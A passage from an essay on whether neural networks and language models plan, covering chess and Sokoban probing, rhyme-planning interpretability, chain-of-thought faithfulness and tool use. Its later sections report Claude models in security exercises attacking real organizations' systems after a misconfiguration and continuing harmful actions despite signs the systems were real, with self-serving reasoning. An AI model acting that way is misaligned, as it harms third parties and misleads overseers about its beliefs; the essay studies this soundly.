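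Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network sometimes identifies the right move but doesn't play it. They read off the move each layer would have chosen and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working much as usual in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace them with safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Language models can show a related gap. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that they write out deep searches but choose their moves by shallow ones.

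So a system can work out a good line of play without choosing it. Even when Leela's network does play the right move, it doesn't form anything like an intention. In the knight puzzle, it doesn't store the checkmate it has prepared, so after Black takes the knight, it has to find the rook's move again from the new position. A human player who had seen the combination would normally carry on with it.

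A network that plays Sokoban comes closer to keeping a plan. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto target squares, and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that learned the game by trial and error, again without a programmed search. The network has a memory that lasts from one move to the next, and parts of that memory work like maps of the board, marking the squares from which a box will later go up, down, left or right.

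The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. It resembles STRIPS, which also works both forward from the start and backward from the goal. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last steps, and another path can take its place. If two routes are equally good, the one with the slightly stronger signal suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

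The stored paths also affect what the network does. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these maps had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same kind of information from the 37 other parts of the memory lowered it by 10.5%. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, the network can keep the second box's route stored until the first box has gone through.

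This network therefore stores a plan, chooses between alternatives and uses the plan to guide its later moves, all of which Bratman expects of an intention. He also expects an intention to resist reconsideration without being immune to it. Sokoban is a poor test of that because nothing in the warehouse moves unless the player moves it, so the network rarely receives new information that would justify revising its plan.

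## When a language model writes a character's plan, has any planning been done?

The chess and Sokoban networks turn positions into moves, while a language model turns text into more text, and a text can describe a plan without containing one. If someone asks a model for a story in which a thief plans a robbery, the thief is imaginary, and the planning might be too. If any planning did take place, there is a further question of whether the plan is the model's or the character's.

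### Simulators and characters

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explained how this produces a chatbot. The developer puts a hidden introduction before the user's first message, presenting what follows as a conversation with a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would write next, so the model plays that part. They called the model and its sampling routine a simulator, and the characters simulacra. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. They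 were describing models fresh from training on text, before the further training that developers usually add, such as rewarding good answers.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, gives a formal account of this kind of simulation. It depends on an observer, who has a causal model of the thing simulated and a way of reading the language model's output. The simulation succeeds if

M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L)).

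The left side gives the probabilities of the outcomes the observer expects. On the right, M_L(Pr_L) gives the probabilities of the language model's outputs, and τ translates those outputs into outcomes.

Simmons's example is a fair coin. The observer expects heads half the time and reads the word "Heads" as the coin landing heads. Suppose the model gives "Heads" a probability of 51% and "Tails" 49%. If the sampling routine always picks the likelier word, it prints "Heads" every time and the simulation fails. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, "Heads" comes up one percentage point too often, and the simulation succeeds for an observer who tolerates that error.

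Two friends could use this simulated coin to decide who pays for lunch, so a random choice really takes place, even though no physical coin is tossed. But Simmons's condition requires only that the outcomes match. A model could meet it by writing the plans a good thief would write, without arriving at them as a thief would. If the observer's model of the thief included the steps of a search, something in the simulator would have to correspond to those steps, but in Simmons's setup the observer reads only the output tokens. So we can accept that a language model simulates planners without knowing whether it plans.

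### A brilliant line and a winning line

A model might write, "Vera stared at the board and worked out a brilliant winning line." This sentence depicts planning, as a film of a calculator depicts calculation. It doesn't include the winning line itself, so someone who didn't know how a knight moves could have written it.

Suppose the story gives the position. Black has a king on h8, a rook on d8, and pawns on g7 and h7. Vera, playing White, has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. She moves her queen to g8, giving check. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards g8, so the rook has to. Then she moves the knight to f7, giving checkmate, because Black's rook and pawns fill every square the king could escape to.

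Anyone with a chess set can check that this line works. The text contains a solution no matter who or what wrote it, so something must have found the solution, copied it, or reached it by luck. White has 34 legal moves at the start and 9 after the rook takes the queen, so picking White's moves at random would produce this line about once in 306 attempts. For longer lines, the chance soon becomes negligible.

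Copying is a more serious possibility, since this queen sacrifice is an old trick that appears in many chess books. But the trick doesn't always work. If Black also had a bishop on g6, the bishop could take the knight, and Vera would have lost both her queen and her knight. A writer who gets many new positions right, including some where the familiar trick fails, is doing more than copying.

The same contrast applies to the robbery. "By midnight Marco had a flawless plan for stealing the diamond" contains no steps. Suppose instead that the curator's key opens the display case, the key is in a coat in the cloakroom, the cloakroom closes at nine, and a guard passes the case every hour. Marco takes the key before nine and opens the case just after the guard passes. This is a plan in the STRIPS sense, because the preconditions of each step hold when he reaches it.

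A workable plan is easier to produce in fiction than in chess, because an author who gets stuck can change the building to suit the plan, for example by adding an unlocked window. A better test is to fix the facts first and then ask for the steps. Even then, a workable plan wouldn't show that the model had searched for it, since Thompson's endgame table produced perfect moves by looking them up. To find out whether a language model searches at all, we have to look inside it.

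### Choosing the rhyme first

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known evidence in 2025. They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had written one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the language model. It breaks the model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a single concept, and lets researchers trace how one feature influences another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed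 too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may have improvised the rest, or the method may have failed to detect its planning.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on the later Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one network to turn the model's internal numbers into an English description, and another to turn the description back into numbers. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and adjusted the model's numbers to match. The model then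 wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and one line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions also contain invented details, so the changed rhymes are better evidence than the descriptions.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning a word only if the model represents the word in advance and that representation influences the words that come before it. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", but this doesn't count as planning because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was. Hanna and Ameisen also object that most earlier research looked for a goal inside the model but not for reasoning about how to reach it.

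Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters usually wrote "an", and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so it was planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets, and could often switch the larger models to a new rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words had.

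Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance. When they pushed a model toward a different rhyme, earlier words in the line changed too. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

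These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A model can pass Maar and colleagues' test by preparing for the rhyme only in the last few words, because many writers would follow "bathed in a golden" with "light". In the one model whose mechanism they traced in detail, the parts that carry the rhyme mattered mostly toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that prepared short phrases, such as "in the night", but not whole lines.

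Information about a rhyme can also be present without having any effect. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from the numbers at the line break in the largest models of three families. They swapped in the numbers from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did almost nothing, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. Such a model may determine the rhyming sound only when it reaches the end of the line.

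Not every model plans the rabbit couplet either. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" had no effect until the final word, so the model seems to have improvised. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, which required sorting a list of pairs by the second item, it wrote a comma partly because of a "1" that it would need several symbols later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

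In the successful cases, the model selects a goal and adjusts earlier steps to suit it, much as STRIPS worked back from "fetch parcel". But these plans cover only a word or a phrase, and nobody found the model comparing many routes. Most of the models are also far smaller than those now in use, so their failures aren't good evidence about the largest models.

This evidence also does not show that a model planned Marco's robbery. Choosing "rabbit" in advance is planning a line of verse rather than an event in the poem. A novelist can carefully plan a chapter in which the hero acts on impulse. To show that a model planned the robbery, researchers would have to find that its representation of a later step, such as opening the case, affected whether it wrote an earlier one, such as taking the key.

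### Does written reasoning do any work?

A model can also plan in the text it writes. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This might be real working, like a person's long division, or only a depiction of working. Researchers can apply the same test that distinguished a calculator from a film of one, by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

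*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this test to 16 leading models by removing steps from their reasoning. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using rewards, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. A step may have mattered even if removing it didn't change the answer, since the model may have redone it. Some tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, also hardly need written reasoning.

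Other experiments suggest that models often decide before they write out their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the reasoning with three dots, or inserts a mistake that points to the opposite answer, and concludes that models often reason after they have chosen an answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

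But *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that written reasoning does control the decisions of models that choose which way a vehicle should go. When the researchers replaced the reasoning, the decisions followed the new reasoning, and further tests suggested that the models weren't just copying words such as "left" and "right".

Some steps in a model's written reasoning can affect its answer while others in the same passage do not. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely each answer was after every step. The model usually tried out guesses and then settled on an answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps made no difference to the answer's probability. Stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

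If a model writes three pages about how Marco weighed his options, the first page might be part of a search for a plan, while the other two only depict one. Even if all three pages only depict a search, the model may have found the plan internally before it began to write. Written reasoning that didn't help produce the plan therefore shows only that any search happened elsewhere.

### When the text operates tools

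Marco's plan has no effect outside the story because nothing acts on the words. But developers can connect a language model to a program that treats certain outputs as commands, to open a file or send an email, for example, and adds the results to the text. The model can then respond to them, much as the parcel planner could when the key wasn't on its hook.

Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, compares this with a thermostat. A thermostat has a simple model of the world, in which flipping a switch warms the room, but it also has a sensor and the switch itself. According to Milička, a language model alone has only the model of the world and isn't an agent, but once it is connected to the world, the characters it simulates can behave like agents. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly conceded that when role-play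 can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models taking part in cybersecurity exercises had broken into real organizations' systems in four incidents. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

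"Simulation" here means a test environment, where actions should have no consequences outside. Searle meant a process whose states track those of something else, such as a storm. Much of what happens in a test environment can be unsimulated in Searle's sense, since programs really run and deleted files really disappear. The models could have done exactly the same planning if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. The faulty connection changed the effects of their plans, just as a search about a parcel led to the removal of a parcel once a robot was plugged in.

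The incidents are evidence that the models did more than depict plans. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody had prepared a route through systems that the models weren't supposed to reach. In one incident, when an approach failed, the model found another way to get what it needed and used the result in later steps. It may have learned each technique from its training data, but it could hardly have copied the whole sequence.

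The models' statements about their situation were less reliable. One model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had accepted such statements as the explanation for the attacks. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from points partway through the incident, giving it clearer signs that the systems were real. It kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

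### Can there be a plan without a goal?

A skeptic can accept all this evidence and say it shows only text, some of it connected to machinery. On this view, a model may produce a workable plan because such plans are likely continuations of its input, but nothing in the model has goals or intentions. Shanahan and colleagues held that the simulator has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

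A model may well write a plan because it is a likely continuation, which leaves open how the model arrives at it. To predict the moves that solve a new chess position, a system must get the solution somehow, and one way is to work it out. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it can lead a network to develop whatever internal steps achieve it. Leela's network, for example, learned to look ahead in chess although nobody programmed it to.

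A fixed amount of computation per token limits how much a language model can search before producing the next one, but it doesn't show that the model does no searching. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The limit does rule out examining every line of a long chess game before the next token. But a small search can fit within it, and a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning can use the results of earlier steps in later ones.

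Plan search needs a goal only in a thin sense, like the statement that STRIPS had to make true. The word "rabbit" plays a similar role in the couplet, since it affects which words come before it. If the skeptic means that the model doesn't care how the poem ends, that may be true, but plan search doesn't require caring about the outcome.

The skeptic's case is stronger for intentions, which on Bratman's account settle what one will do. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object, because it never settled on one. Similarly, a model that has written half of Marco's plan may not have settled on the second half, and generating the ending twice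 could produce two different robberies.

This is easy to change, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. The chatbot could write down its object in notes that the user doesn't see and consult them before each answer. A model that works for hours with tools can keep a written plan in the same way, which can guide its later steps and rule out alternatives. Such a plan would have much of what the parcel robot's stored plan had. Searle would still say that the notes mean nothing to the model, and adding notes or tools is no answer to that objection.

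The incidents don't settle the matter either. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which fits the skeptic's view that such a system continues whatever someone starts. But the models kept at those tasks through many obstacles, as someone with an intention would. They were less reliable about dropping a task for a good reason. One model stopped its attack when it realized that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.
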